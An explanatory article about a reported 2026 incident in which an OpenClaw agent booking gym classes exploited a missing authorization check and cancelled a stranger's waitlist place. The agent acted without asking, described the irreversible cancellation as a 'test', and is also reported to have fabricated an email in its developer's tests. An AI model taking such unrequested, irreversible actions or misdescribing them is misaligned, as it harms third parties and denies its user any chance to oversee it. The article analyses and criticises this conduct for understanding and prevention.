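# The AI agent that cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waitlist (reported August 2026)

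## AI agents, OpenClaw and online waitlists in early 2026

In April 2026 an AI agent cancelled a stranger's place on the waitlist for a gym class in Australia. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending web requests, as well as write text. The agent's user, Andrew Bird of Melbourne, had asked it to book classes for him but had not asked it to remove anybody. He wrote about this on his employer's website at the time, and it became world news on 10 August, when ABC News Australia reported it.

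Bird is head of AI at Affinda, an Australian technology company. He had already used the same agent to manage his email and calendar and book restaurants, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC's report.

### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn one into an agent, a developer adds software that gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for tool calls, which are short pieces of text in a fixed format that name a tool and supply its inputs. The software then runs the tool and passes the result back to the model as text. Bird used OpenClaw, open-source agent software whose documentation lists tools for running commands, operating a browser, searching the web and sending messages, among many others.

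The model works in a loop, reading the goal and choosing a tool call, then reading the result and choosing again. According to *The Agent Loop*, langcraft-flux's guide to OpenClaw's code, after each choice the software checks whether the user's settings permit the tool, runs it, adds the result to the conversation history, and calls the model again with the updated history. The loop ends when the model gives an answer that contains no tool call, when the number of calls reaches a cap, or when something aborts the run. The default time limit in OpenClaw's documentation is 48 hours, so one instruction can set off many steps.

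If a user types "book me into Thursday's 6 am class", the model might first call the browser tool and open the gym's timetable. The result comes back as text, including a note that booking opens on Monday. The model could then report this to the user and stop, set a timer for Monday, or look for some other way to make the booking today. The choice depends on the model's training and on everything in the history so far, not on a script written by a programmer. If the website refuses a request, the model reads the refusal as another result and then chooses what to do next.

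People find agents useful because agents work out the steps toward a goal themselves, which also means that a user who supplies the goal has not chosen the steps. Deni Ellis Béchard, who tried the software for Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, sent his agent some voice memos and asked for transcripts. The agent downloaded transcription software from the code-sharing site GitHub, installed it on his computer, ran it and saved the text to his desktop. Béchard was pleased, but he had asked only for transcripts, and the agent had decided to install a new program.

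An agent can also do much more than a person can by clicking. When a gym member presses "Book" in an app, the app sends a short message asking the booking company's server to reserve a place for that member in that class. The interface that receives these messages is called an API, and any booking system with an app needs one. Any program that can send web traffic can send the same message with a different date, or a message for which the app has no button, but it works only if the server accepts it.

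OpenClaw agents usually have the means to do this. An early tool list that the programmer Simon Willison published includes tools for fetching web pages, controlling a browser, and running shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. An agent using the browser tool in the ordinary way is mostly limited to what a person could click, but a single shell command can send a request with any content to any address. Greying out a button on a booking page stops a person using the page, but an agent with a shell can still send the request unless the server refuses it.

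Bird's agent took a route of this kind. According to Status-Q (2026), a weblog that quoted the ABC's report the day after it appeared, the agent discovered that the booking software had an API it could use. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the API was built with GraphQL, a language for requesting and changing stored data. He left out the commands that the agent ran.

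### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began OpenClaw in November 2025. He had left his previous company in 2023 with a reported €100 million and then found himself "staring and feeling empty", he told an interviewer, as quoted in Fortune (2026). The software was called Clawdbot until Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, complained that the name was too close to its own. It then became Moltbot and, three days later, on 30 January 2026, OpenClaw. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

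OpenClaw is agent software that works with a separate language model, which the user chooses from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer. The user installs OpenClaw on a home computer or a rented server, links it to a messaging app, and sends it instructions through the app. Bird used WhatsApp and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent's access depends on its settings, and the usual settings are permissive. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security documentation, the assistant can run any shell command, read and write files, use network services and, if given access to WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. On a standard installation with one trusted user, it runs commands on the computer without asking for approval, which the documentation describes as a deliberate choice to make the software pleasant to use. To limit what commands can access, the user has to switch on a sandbox,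 an enclosed environment for running them. The documentation advises people to "start with the smallest access that still works" and states that no setup is perfectly secure.

Much of that advice deals with strangers who message the agent or hide instructions in a web page it reads. It helps less when the owner makes an honest request and the agent carries it out in a way the owner would have vetoed, because under the default settings the owner does not see a command before it runs. An agent that books classes in someone's name also needs access to that person's gym account, and its requests then look like the member's own on the server.

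Opinions differ on whether agents are useful enough to justify the access they need. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, said agents undo decades of work on security boundaries "by design", because they are useless without access to files and passwords. Status-Q called running OpenClaw at all "a seductive but stupidly risky move". Bird knowingly accepted the risk, writing that getting real value out of such agents usually means giving them "fairly generous permissions". Even after the gym episode, he thought the permissions were worth granting. He did not publish his settings, so it is unclear whether he had tightened any of the defaults.

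Many other people were using OpenClaw by then. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and Willison (2026) noted on 15 February that OpenClaw had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors, less than three months after its first code appeared. By March it had passed 250,000 stars and overtaken React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, as the most-starred software project on the site, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*, which also reports more than two million visitors in a single week. Stars and visits measure interest better than use, since starring a project takes one click and installing an agent takes some effort. The best figure for installations is rough and dates from later in 2026. OpenClaw's site cites a Fast Company article that put the number at half a million systems. Most of the early users seem to have been technical people. In March, Krebs on Security (2026), a news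 site on computer crime, described such agents as growing in popularity "with developers and IT workers", a description that roughly fits Bird.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, about two months before the gym booking. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.6* ranks the model second of the 156 the research group was tracking at the time, using a score that combines many test results.

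Anthropic's launch announcement presented the model as suited to long, independent work. It planned more carefully than its predecessor, worked for longer on tasks that require tools, and had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents complete tasks through shell commands. Anthropic also reported that the model had become better at cybersecurity, and added six new detectors for misuse of that skill. Bird's model was unusually good at finding its way around other people's software. In the company's own tests, it showed a low rate of misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, and behaved about as well as any model Anthropic had made.

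Newer models have since overtaken it, and Epoch AI later placed it 42nd of 248. Dubach (2026) noted on 7 November that Anthropic had reclassified it as a legacy model and now pointed customers to Claude Opus 5.5 for most work and Claude Fable 5.1 for the hardest.

### Class bookings and waitlists

Gyms commonly ration places in popular classes with a booking window, the period before a class when members can reserve a place. A window that opens a week ahead prevents members from booking months of classes in advance, but many try to book as soon as it opens. Bird built his bot because the classes filled up fast and he was tired of "refresh roulette", reloading the page in the hope of a free place.

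If a class has twelve places, the first twelve members to book get confirmed bookings. The thirteenth joins the waitlist at position 1, the next at position 2, and so on. When someone with a confirmed booking cancels, the software typically gives the place to the person at position 1 and moves everyone else up. Some systems send out an offer and wait for a reply instead of assigning the place automatically.

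A waitlist place gives only a chance of getting in, and that chance falls steeply along the queue. If each of the twelve confirmed members has a 10 per cent chance of cancelling, independently of the others, the person at position 1 will get in about 72 per cent of the time. The person at position 3 needs three cancellations, which happens about 11 per cent of the time, and the person at position 4 needs four, which happens under 3 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and real cancellations are not independent, since more members cancel on wet mornings, but the chance would fall in much the same way at any gym.

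A person on a class waitlist moves up when somebody in the class cancels, which frees a place, or when somebody further up the waitlist drops out, which shortens the queue but leaves the class full. Bird's agent caused the second kind of move by cancelling the place of the person at position 1 when Bird was at position 4. According to the agent's own message to Bird, which SigmaLive reproduces, that person lost a place on the waitlist, though news reports have sometimes called it a "booking" or a "reservation".

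### Authentication and authorization

Before acting on a request, a booking server has to check who is making it (authentication) and whether that person is allowed to take the requested action (authorization).

A hotel uses both authentication and authorization. The receptionist authenticates guests by checking their passports, and the lock on each room enforces authorization by opening only to that room's card. If every lock opened to every card, any guest could enter any room, however carefully the receptionist checked passports.

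Logging in to a booking site authenticates a member, but the site must also check that the member is authorized to make each request, because a properly logged-in member can still send a request that concerns another member's place. The flaw in the gym's software was in authorization. Men's Fitness pointed out that nobody had stolen a password; the server apparently did not check whether the person cancelling a place had the right to do so.

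## What the agent did, step by step

Bird has described these events twice, in his April post and in August to the ABC, whose report other outlets then relayed. The post covers the booking request, the workaround for the booking window and the email to the booking provider. Only the August coverage includes the step in between, when the agent cancelled a stranger's place on a waitlist. In April Bird wrote that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had done so.

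### The booking request

Both accounts begin with Bird asking the agent to get him a place in one of his gym's popular morning classes, because he did not want to spend time on it himself. He told the ABC he was on the couch thinking "Gee, this is a chore", according to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026). In his post he summed up the request as "book me into Pilates on Thursday", which may not be the exact message he typed.

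The agent replied within minutes that it had found a way to book Bird into classes well before the gym meant to allow it, according to the ABC report that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). Bird's post supports this, but it is unclear how far ahead the agent could book. Bird wrote "months", while the passages of the ABC's report that Status-Q and Schneier quote give both "months" and "several weeks".

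The outlets also disagree on whether the agent made any early bookings or only found that it could. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) reports that it booked classes weeks ahead, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that it booked them months ahead. In Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent only "offered him the option". Bird's wording, that the bot "could book classes", fits either version. If the agent did make the bookings, then before Bird asked about a waitlist, he already held places that other members could not yet reserve.

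### The question about the waitlist

The August coverage is the only source for what happened from this point until the email to the booking provider. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week. The ABC, as quoted by Schneier, reported that he "asked if it was possible to move him to the top of the list".

Other outlets paraphrase the question differently. In *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, the BBC's cyber correspondent, Tidy (2026), wrote that Bird "wondered if" the agent could move him up. In Cyber Daily's version, he asked it to see if it could find a better slot. "Is it possible?" is a yes-or-no question, while "see if you can" is a request to try. But people often ask "is it possible?" as a way of making a request. A diner who asks whether it is possible to sit by the window usually wants the table.

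A commenter on Schneier's blog asked why Bird was alarmed that the bot had moved him up when he had asked it to. The objection has some force, because anyone at position 4 who asks to be moved to the top is asking to get ahead of three other people. Bird also made this request after the agent had told him about its way round the booking window, and the reports do not mention him objecting to that.

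Engadget was kinder to Bird and wondered how he could have used the agent more responsibly, since he "just asked the agent to book a gym appointment". That describes his first request but leaves out his question about the waitlist. Before asking that question, he could have found out how the agent had got past the booking window and told it to follow the gym's rules.

Even if Bird's question was really an instruction, he had not told the agent to remove anybody, as Fox News pointed out. The agent acted as if he wanted the move made and as if it was acceptable for another member to lose their place. It could have answered his question without changing the waitlist. It could have said that he would have to wait for people to drop out, or told him that it might be able to cancel other members' places and asked whether he wanted that.

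### The cancellation

In its next message, as the outlets quote it, the agent reported a cancellation it had already made. It wrote that the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". After a gap in the quoted text, the message continues, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and adds that the request "actually went through". It ends, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

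The agent's words are better documented than Bird's question. Willison posted the same passage on the day the ABC's report appeared, and PhoneArena reproduced an image of the chat, which it credited to the ABC. But the messages are only the agent's report of what happened on the server, and neither the gym nor the booking provider has publicly confirmed the cancellation.

The agent described the cancellation as a test, but the test cancelled a real person's place. Bird learned of it only when he read the result, so he had no chance to refuse.

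Bird also got much less than he had asked about. He was third on the waitlist, and the class was still full. The displaced member had lost only a waitlist place. Some of the coverage obscures this. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had kicked a participant "out of the class", and the headline on Tidy's article suggests that the hack got Bird a place.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice the day after the ABC's report and relied on that report for the facts. ASD (2026) wrote that the removal "achieved the task the user requested in an unintended way". The removal was unintended, but it did not achieve the task, because Bird had asked to reach the top of the list and the agent had moved Bird up only one place.

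The agent would have had to cancel two more people's places to move Bird to the top the same way. The word "already" in its message could mean that it treated the first cancellation as a start. PhoneArena wrote that the agent "started canceling other people's reservations", but its message and the other outlets mention only one cancellation.

### The attempt to undo it

Bird asked the agent to reverse the cancellation. According to Cyber Daily, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back." The agent said the displaced member was "gone from the waitlist" and would have to rejoin by themselves, "which would put them at the back".

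PhoneArena explains that the agent could remove the person but not put them back because only the command for cancelling a reservation lacked an authorization check. The commands for making a reservation and joining a waitlist both had one, so the agent could not join a waitlist in another member's name. Even if it could have, the new entry would have gone to the end of the queue. Putting the person back at position 1 would probably have required someone at the gym or the booking provider who could edit the list.

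The agent also apologized, in words that Tom's Hardware quotes in its headline as "sorry about that". According to Cyber Daily, it promised to leave other people's places alone and to test in future with a "dry-run approach rather than a live call". In a dry run, a program works out what a request would do without carrying it out. A dry run would have been the right precaution here, if the booking system allowed one.

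The promise gave the next person on the waitlist little protection. It added a few lines to the conversation history but did not change what the agent could do, and the same request would presumably have worked again until the booking provider fixed the server.

### The report to the booking provider

Bird then told the agent to email the booking provider about the flaw, a step described in both his April post and the later coverage. He called the message a "responsible disclosure email", the usual term for a private warning that gives a software maker time to fix a flaw before others learn of it. By his account, the email explained the problem, suggested fixes, and compared the faulty GraphQL mutations (requests that change stored data) with others in the same system that did check authorization.

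Bird was impressed by how helpful the agent was at this stage, but he added, "I had to tell it to write that email." The email reported the flaw, which the agent had used without being told to.

The agent also sent Bird the draft for approval, according to Fox News, and Men's Fitness reports that he approved the email before it went out. The agent therefore let Bird review a polite email to a company's support desk, which could have done little harm, but gave him no chance to review the cancellation of a stranger's place beforehand.

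The accounts differ slightly on who received the email. According to the BBC report reprinted by SigmaLive, Bird asked the agent to alert the gym's owners. Bird wrote that the email was for "support", and Fox News and Men's Fitness name the software provider as the recipient. The software provider fits better with a message about faulty mutations.

Bird does not mention the displaced member in his description of the email. The booking provider may have been able to restore that person's place if it learned in time whose place had been cancelled, but the class was only days away. No public account shows that the provider restored it. Cyber Daily reports that the company declined to comment on "specific security matters" when the ABC asked about the flaw.

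Bird told the ABC that he had not meant to cancel anybody's place. He said it was "not the end of the world" but was "a warning signal to use it responsibly".

### How much the displaced member lost

One lost waitlist place is a small harm, but it was considerably larger than Bird's gain. To compare the two with invented numbers, suppose the class has 20 places, each person in it has an independent 10 per cent chance of dropping out, and nobody leaves the waitlist voluntarily.

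The chance that nobody drops out is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so the person at position 1 gets in about 88 per cent of the time. Bird, at position 4, misses out if three or fewer people drop out. The chances of exactly none, one, two and three dropouts are about 12, 27, 29 and 19 per cent. These add up to about 87 per cent, so Bird has about a 13 per cent chance of getting in.

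When the agent cancels the place at position 1, everyone behind it moves up and takes over the chance of the person who was just ahead:

| Person | Chance before the cancellation | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced member, at position 1 | 88% | 0% |
| Person at position 2 | 61% | 88% |
| Person at position 3 | 32% | 61% |
| Bird, at position 4 | 13% | 32% |
| Person at position 5, if there is one | 4% | 13% |

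Bird's chance rises by 19 percentage points and the displaced member's falls by 88. Most of the chance the displaced member loses goes to other people in the queue, who had not asked for anything and presumably never learned why they moved up. The people at positions 2 and 3 each gain more than Bird does.

The agent could have moved Bird from fourth to third by cancelling any one of the three places ahead of him. Cancelling the place at position 3 would still have been wrong, but that person would have lost a 32 per cent chance. The person the agent actually removed lost an 88 per cent chance, the highest of the three.

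Rejoining the waitlist would have recovered little of the displaced member's chance of getting a place. If four people were originally on the waitlist, the member would have come back at position 4, with a 13 per cent chance. If there were six, they would have come back at position 6, with a chance of about 1 per cent. They would also have had to notice that their place was gone, and the reports do not mention anyone telling them.

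The figures depend heavily on the dropout rate. At 20 per cent, Bird's chance would rise from 59 to 79 per cent and the displaced member's would fall from 99 per cent to zero. If nobody dropped out of the class, the cancellation would not have changed who got in.

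## The missing authorization check

The agent could cancel another member's place because the booking provider's server apparently did not check whose place it was. The provider has not published its code, but Bird's post and the agent's messages suggest a well-known kind of mistake.

### How a GraphQL mutation cancels a place

In GraphQL, the programmers who build an API decide which mutations, or data-changing requests, exist, and choose each one's name and inputs. *Mutations*, a page of GraphQL's official documentation, gives the example of `deleteStarship`, which takes a starship's identifier and deletes that starship's record.

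A mutation for cancelling a gym reservation would work much the same way. Suppose Bird's own reservation has the identifier 5509. When he presses "Cancel", the app sends the server the mutation's name and 5509. A program that writes its own requests can send 5512 instead, and if 5512 is a stranger's reservation, only the server can stop the cancellation. The agent used a command for "cancelling other people's reservations" to take somebody off a waitlist, so the provider probably stores a waitlist place as a kind of reservation.

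The agent needed the mutation's name and the identifier of the stranger's place, and Bird did not publish how it found either. The gym's app presumably uses the same mutation for its own "Cancel" button, so the agent may have found the name in the app's code or traffic. It may also have used introspection, a GraphQL feature that returns a description of everything an API can do. According to the *GraphQL Cheat Sheet*, a free guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), GraphQL software often comes with introspection switched on and available without a login. The identifier could have come with the waitlist data that the server sent to the app, or the agent could have guessed it if the provider numbered its records in sequence.

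The agent could have cancelled the stranger's place while logged in as Bird, and it needed only one identifier that was not his. A sceptical commenter on Schneier's blog argued that the story could be true only if the gym had exposed its full waitlist to the internet and let the bot pose as anyone, but the flaw requires neither.

### What the server should have checked

Before cancelling a reservation, a server should find out who is logged in, whether that member owns the reservation, and whether the rules of the class still allow a cancellation. The following pseudocode is invented and is not the provider's code. It has the fault that the agent described:

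```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: BROKEN VERSION

cancelReservation(reservationId):
    member = the member who is logged in
    if there is no such member:
        refuse "Please log in"

    reservation = find the record with reservationId
    delete reservation
    reply "Cancelled"
```

If Bird's account sends the number 5512, the server confirms that Bird is logged in, finds the stranger's record, deletes it and reports success. The code establishes who is asking and then makes no use of the answer. The repaired version, also invented, adds two checks:

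```
INVENTED EXAMPLE: REPAIRED VERSION

cancelReservation(reservationId):
    member = the member who is logged in
    if there is no such member:
        refuse "Please log in"

    reservation = find the record with reservationId
    if there is no such record
       or reservation.owner is not member:
        refuse "No such reservation"

    if the class has already started:
        refuse "Too late to cancel"

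    delete reservation
    reply "Cancelled"
```

Now the same request fails, because Bird does not own reservation 5512. The server gives the same refusal whether the reservation belongs to someone else or does not exist, so a member cannot use the error messages to learn which reservation numbers exist. A working system would also need an exception for gym staff, who sometimes cancel places on members' behalf.

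The broken version lets a user act on a record (the "object", here a reservation) without checking that the user has rights over it. This flaw is called broken object-level authorization, and an older name for much the same thing is insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. OWASP traces it to developers who assume that anyone who has a record's identifier is entitled to the record. The assumption is easy to make because the gym's app shows members a "Cancel" button only beside their own places. As long as everyone uses the app, the broken and repaired versions behave identically.

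The flaw is also hard to notice from the server. *Broken Access Control*, a guide from the security-testing company StackHawk, points out that the person making the request is usually logged in and often a paying customer, as Bird was, so the session looks normal.

A published vulnerability in OpenCTI, an open-source platform where security teams keep information about threats, closely resembles the gym's. According to *CVE-2025-61781 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, OpenCTI's GraphQL mutation for deleting workspaces did not verify who owned them. A user could delete another user's workspace by supplying its identifier. The identifiers were UUIDs, long codes that are practically impossible to guess, but this did not help once a user had obtained one.

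### The booking-window fault

The agent first discovered that it could book classes before booking opened. This was a different fault, in which the server failed to check the date. Bird called both faults "authorization flaws", but the ownership check in the repaired pseudocode would not have stopped an early booking, because the agent was booking in Bird's name and Bird was entitled to book once the window opened.

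The provider most likely enforced the booking window only in the app, by hiding future classes or disabling their buttons. The server would then have accepted a booking for any class that existed. To fix this, the booking mutation should check that booking has opened for the class. The check has to use the server's own clock, because a program can put any date in a request.

*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a July 2023 advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and two US agencies, distinguishes syntactic validation, which tests whether an input has the right form, from logical validation, which tests whether it makes sense and fits the system's design. A request in April for a class in July can have a valid class identifier and still break the gym's rules.

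Security guides often class both faults as access control problems. Ostorlab's *Insecure Access Control*, for example, recommends in one list that software enforce both record ownership and business-specific limits. But the two faults affected other members differently. An early booking slightly disadvantages everyone who waits for the window to open, and Bird could have reversed it by cancelling his own reservation. The cancellation took one person's place, which Bird could not restore.

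### How common the flaw is

OWASP's best-known publication ranks security risks in web applications. Broken access control, the category for all failures to limit what users can see and do, came first in the 2021 edition and again in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). On average, 3.73 per cent of the applications tested had at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses. Organisations contributed data on more than 2.8 million applications.

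The percentage is only a rough guide to how many systems have the gym's flaw. It covers 40 weaknesses, many of them unrelated to one customer changing another's records. But OWASP also acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically, and automatic tools often miss this kind of flaw. A scanner can detect that a request to cancel reservation 5512 succeeded, but it cannot determine whether the request should have succeeded without information about who owns the reservation. The ACSC advisory warns that some scanners cannot detect the flaw at all and that others need special configuration. The ranking also reflects more than frequency, since cryptographic failures came fourth despite turning up in slightly more applications (3.80 per cent).

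Broken object-level authorization is at the top of OWASP's separate list for APIs. The current edition dates from 2023, and Axway (2026), a software company, noted at the start of this year that OWASP had not published a newer one. *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls the flaw "the most common and damaging API vulnerability". ISACA says this is because servers often do not fully track what each user's app is doing and rely on the identifiers the app sends. OWASP's own entry, in the Japanese translation *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, rates the flaw as widespread, easy to exploit and easy to detect, with a moderate technical impact. It is easy to detect, despite the trouble that scanners have with it, because an attacker can usually tell from the server's reply whether a request worked, which is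 how the agent learned that its request "actually went through".

MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, ranks narrower types of mistake. In its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), missing authorization rose from ninth place to fourth. "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", a more specific entry that closely fits the gym case, rose from 30th to 24th. The "key" is the identifier that the user supplies. GCVE's *CWE-862 Missing Authorization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 17,371 vulnerabilities under missing authorization. Most entries in such databases concern software that customers install themselves, so a flaw in a booking service that runs on the provider's own servers may never appear in the count.

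These figures make Bird's story technically unsurprising, though they do not confirm it. The mistake the agent found had been at or near the top of security organisations' lists for years, and exploiting it took no new method of attack.

### Why the agent could not undo the cancellation

To cancel a reservation, a program needs to supply only the identifier of an existing record. Joining a waitlist creates a new record, and the server has to determine which member it belongs to. A guide to the OWASP list, *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, advises developers to take such information from the login session, not from the request. If the server follows this advice, a join request from Bird's account can only add Bird. A server that accepts a member's identifier in the request can compare it with the login and refuse the request if they differ. With either design, the agent could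 still have removed the displaced member but could not have added them back.

Bird's post mentions mutations that "correctly enforced authorization", which suggests that the provider's server worked in one of these ways. Bird did not name them, so we can only infer that adding another member was among them, but this fits the agent's statement that it could not restore the person.

Two publications present the inference as fact. PhoneArena attributes the failed undo to checks on booking and joining, and Conduction's *This is going to hurt. Part 4*, a company blog post written with AI assistance, describes "proper checks on creating and joining, none on cancelling". Conduction cites the ABC's report for the case, and PhoneArena also drew on it, so they are probably not independent evidence about the server. Bird also referred to "broken mutations", in the plural, so cancelling may not have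 been the only faulty operation.

A new entry would have gone to the back of the queue anyway, because waitlist software normally orders people by when they joined.

GraphQL has no general undo command that the agent could have used. Its documentation gives the example of a request with two deletions. If the first succeeds and the second fails, GraphQL has no built-in way to reverse the first. A provider that wants users to be able to undo a deletion has to build that feature itself.

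Many services choose not to make deletions reversible. *Duplicate & Delete a Report*, from the documentation for Blue, a work-management service, warns that the command for deleting a report is permanent, with "no soft-delete, archive, or undo". But only the report's creator can use the command. If anyone else sends it, the server replies that it cannot find the report. Permanent deletion is a reasonable design when only the owner can order it. At the gym, a stranger's agent could cancel a member's place on the waitlist. The agent could not reverse the cancellation and, as far as anyone has reported, neither could the member.

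### How much of the blame belongs to the provider

Many of the specialists who commented on the case focused on the software rather than on Bird and his agent. Schneier wrote that AIs will find and exploit "any vulnerability in anything", and that defences have to improve dramatically and very fast. Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety research organisation, told the ABC that the world now runs on "software that has holes" and that highly capable agents break that model (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*).

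There is a good case that the provider was mainly at fault. Only the provider could add the missing check, which takes a line or two of code and would have protected members against everyone, including a spiteful member with some programming knowledge. The provider should have known about the danger, because OWASP had published its first list of API risks in 2019 and the ACSC's 2023 advisory had told developers to check authorization on every request that modifies or deletes data. The displaced member could not inspect the server and had to trust that it would keep their place.

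The ACSC advisory describes these flaws as hard to prevent outside the development process, because each system has its own rules about who may do what and no standard add-on can supply them. Gupta suggests that businesses ask their booking providers what checks separate one customer's account from another's. That is sensible, but the gym, much like its members, would still have to take the answer largely on trust.

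The gym case alone doesn't fully support Schneier's warning, because the flaw was about as easy to exploit as a flaw can be. The more capable systems Bird discussed in the same post are better evidence. He described reports that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, some of them years old. If models can find those, a missing ownership check in a booking system is unlikely to stay hidden for long.

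Agents may also add to the number of such flaws. A commenter on Schneier's blog described a family friend with no software background who was building his own website to manage rentals of his holiday home. The commenter predicted that home-made systems would bring more authorization bugs just as agents were searching for them. This is one anecdote and a guess, but beginners can easily forget ownership checks because a site appears to work without them.

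Criminals were already using automated tools to find these flaws at scale in 2023, according to the ACSC. The gym case was unusual because an ordinary customer who wanted to get into a class was behind the request. Providers that worried mainly about attackers now also have to expect customers' software to try requests the customers would never have thought of.

The missing check explains why the agent could cancel the place, but it is no reason to think the cancellation was acceptable. A hotel guest who discovers that every card opens every door, walks into the room next door and cancels the occupant's stay has done something wrong, even though the lock didn't stop them. The agent's own message described the absence of checks on "other people's reservations", so the message already identified the place as somebody else's.

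The member would have kept their place if the provider's server had checked authorization and rejected the request, or if the agent had never sent it. Blaming the provider for the flaw therefore does not reduce the responsibility of whoever answers for the agent. The provider's failure matters more for prevention, because one repair to the server protects every member from every agent, while making one agent more careful protects members only from that agent.

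### How a provider could repair the system

The most urgent repair is to add an ownership check to every mutation that changes a member's record, including those that change a booking, leave a waitlist or edit a profile. GraphQL-Ruby's *Mutation authorization*, a guide for Ruby programmers, gives a suitable order for the checks. The server confirms that the user may attempt this kind of change, loads the record by its identifier, and then confirms that the user may modify that record. The gym's server seems to have skipped the last step for cancellations.

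Programmers who copy the check into each mutation by hand will eventually forget one, which would explain why a system protected some mutations and not others. GraphQL's *Authorization* recommends keeping the rules in one shared part of the program that every request has to pass through. Inventive HQ's *CWE-862* adds that the system should deny access by default. If a programmer then forgets to write a rule for a new mutation, the command fails for everybody, and complaints from members quickly expose the mistake. Without that default, anyone can use the command, and members have no reason to complain until someone abuses it.

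Replacing sequential numbers with long random identifiers would make it harder to guess the identifier of a stranger's record. The ACSC also recommends this, but cautions developers not to rely on it for security. The OpenCTI flaw shows why. Random identifiers are particularly weak protection for a waitlist, because the app may receive the identifiers of everyone in the queue in order to display it.

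Automated tests can catch a missing check before release, but they need two accounts. A test with one account logs in as a member, cancels that member's own place and confirms that the place is gone, and the broken pseudocode passes it. A better test puts member A on a waitlist, logs in as member B and tries to cancel A's place. The code passes only if the server refuses and A is still in the same position. The provider can run a version of this test for every mutation that takes an identifier, whenever the code changes. A similar test for the booking window would request a class one minute before booking opens.

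Soft deletion would have made the cancellation reversible. The server marks the record as cancelled instead of erasing it and keeps the original joining time, so staff can restore the person to their old position by changing the mark back. But if a place in the class had opened in the meantime and gone to the next person on the waitlist, the restored member would be first in line for a class that was full again. The restore command would also need its own ownership check, or it would become another way to interfere with strangers' bookings.

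Ostorlab repeats the common recommendation to log access-control failures and alert administrators when they pile up. That would have missed the gym case, because the server accepted the agent's request and had no failure to log. For every cancellation, the server should record which account requested it and which account owned the place, and raise an alert if the two differ and the request did not come from staff. This log would also let the provider check whether anyone had used the flaw before Bird's agent did. The provider has not said publicly whether it checked.

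The simplest safeguard for members is an email whenever their place is cancelled, no matter who cancelled it. With that notice, the displaced member could have complained to the gym while the class was still days away. Limiting the number of requests per account, another standard recommendation, would help against a program that tried to cancel every place in a class, but it would not have prevented this one cancellation.

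### Whether the provider fixed the flaw

Nobody has publicly confirmed a fix. Bird's April post mentions neither a reply to the email nor a repair, and the provider declined to discuss security matters with the ABC. Conduction also remarked that the reporting doesn't establish whether the flaw was fixed. The provider may well have repaired the server quietly after the email, since companies that run their own software can change it without telling customers.

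The public record of the OpenCTI flaw names the product, describes the faulty mutation and identifies version 6.8.1 as the fix, so anyone who runs the software can check whether they are safe. Gyms have no such record. Bird called the company "a major software provider", which suggests that many other businesses use the same system, but no outlet has named it. Those businesses cannot tell whether their members' places were open to cancellation, or whether they still are.

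## Why the agent cancelled a real person's place

The agent called the cancellation a test. A test should produce information without the consequences of the real action, but this one changed a live record.

The agent's choice of place is also hard to explain if it was only testing the server. Cancelling a place behind Bird, if anyone was there, would have shown equally well that the server did not check ownership, without benefiting Bird. The agent instead cancelled a place ahead of him and reported his new position as progress. But position 1 is the first entry in the list, and programs that need an example often take the first one, so the choice may mean little.

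### The safer options

Before sending the command, the agent had probably seen that it required only a reservation's identifier, which was reason enough to suspect a flaw. The agent could have stopped there and reported its suspicion to Bird without touching the waitlist. The booking provider could then have tested for the flaw on a copy of its system.

It could also have asked Bird, who was messaging it at the time and could have answered in seconds. But asking would have protected the displaced member only if Bird had said no. A yes would not have made the cancellation acceptable, because Bird had no right to give up somebody else's place.

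A test on Bird's own booking would have put nobody else at risk, but it would have revealed nothing about the flaw, which shows up only with two accounts. A harmless test needed a second account whose owner had agreed to take part. As far as anyone has reported, the agent had access only to Bird's account. It therefore had no harmless way to run the command, and the sensible course was to report the suspicion untested.

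### Specification gaming

One explanation for the choice is specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of Claude Opus 4.6, gives a clear example from the company's own tests. When testers asked the model to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent that, which would not have helped anyone who wanted the original forwarded.

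Several commentators read the gym case this way. Schneier, who gives talks about "AI genies", named after the storybook spirits that grant wishes exactly as worded, wrote that he had been using this sort of example as a hypothetical. ASD linked the case to "goal misalignment" and warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective.

The explanation partly fits. Bird asked about his position on the waitlist, which depends only on how many people are ahead of him, so removing one of them moves him up just as waiting does. But the fake email was useless to the person who had asked for it, whereas moving from fourth to third was a small real gain for Bird, though he objected to the method.

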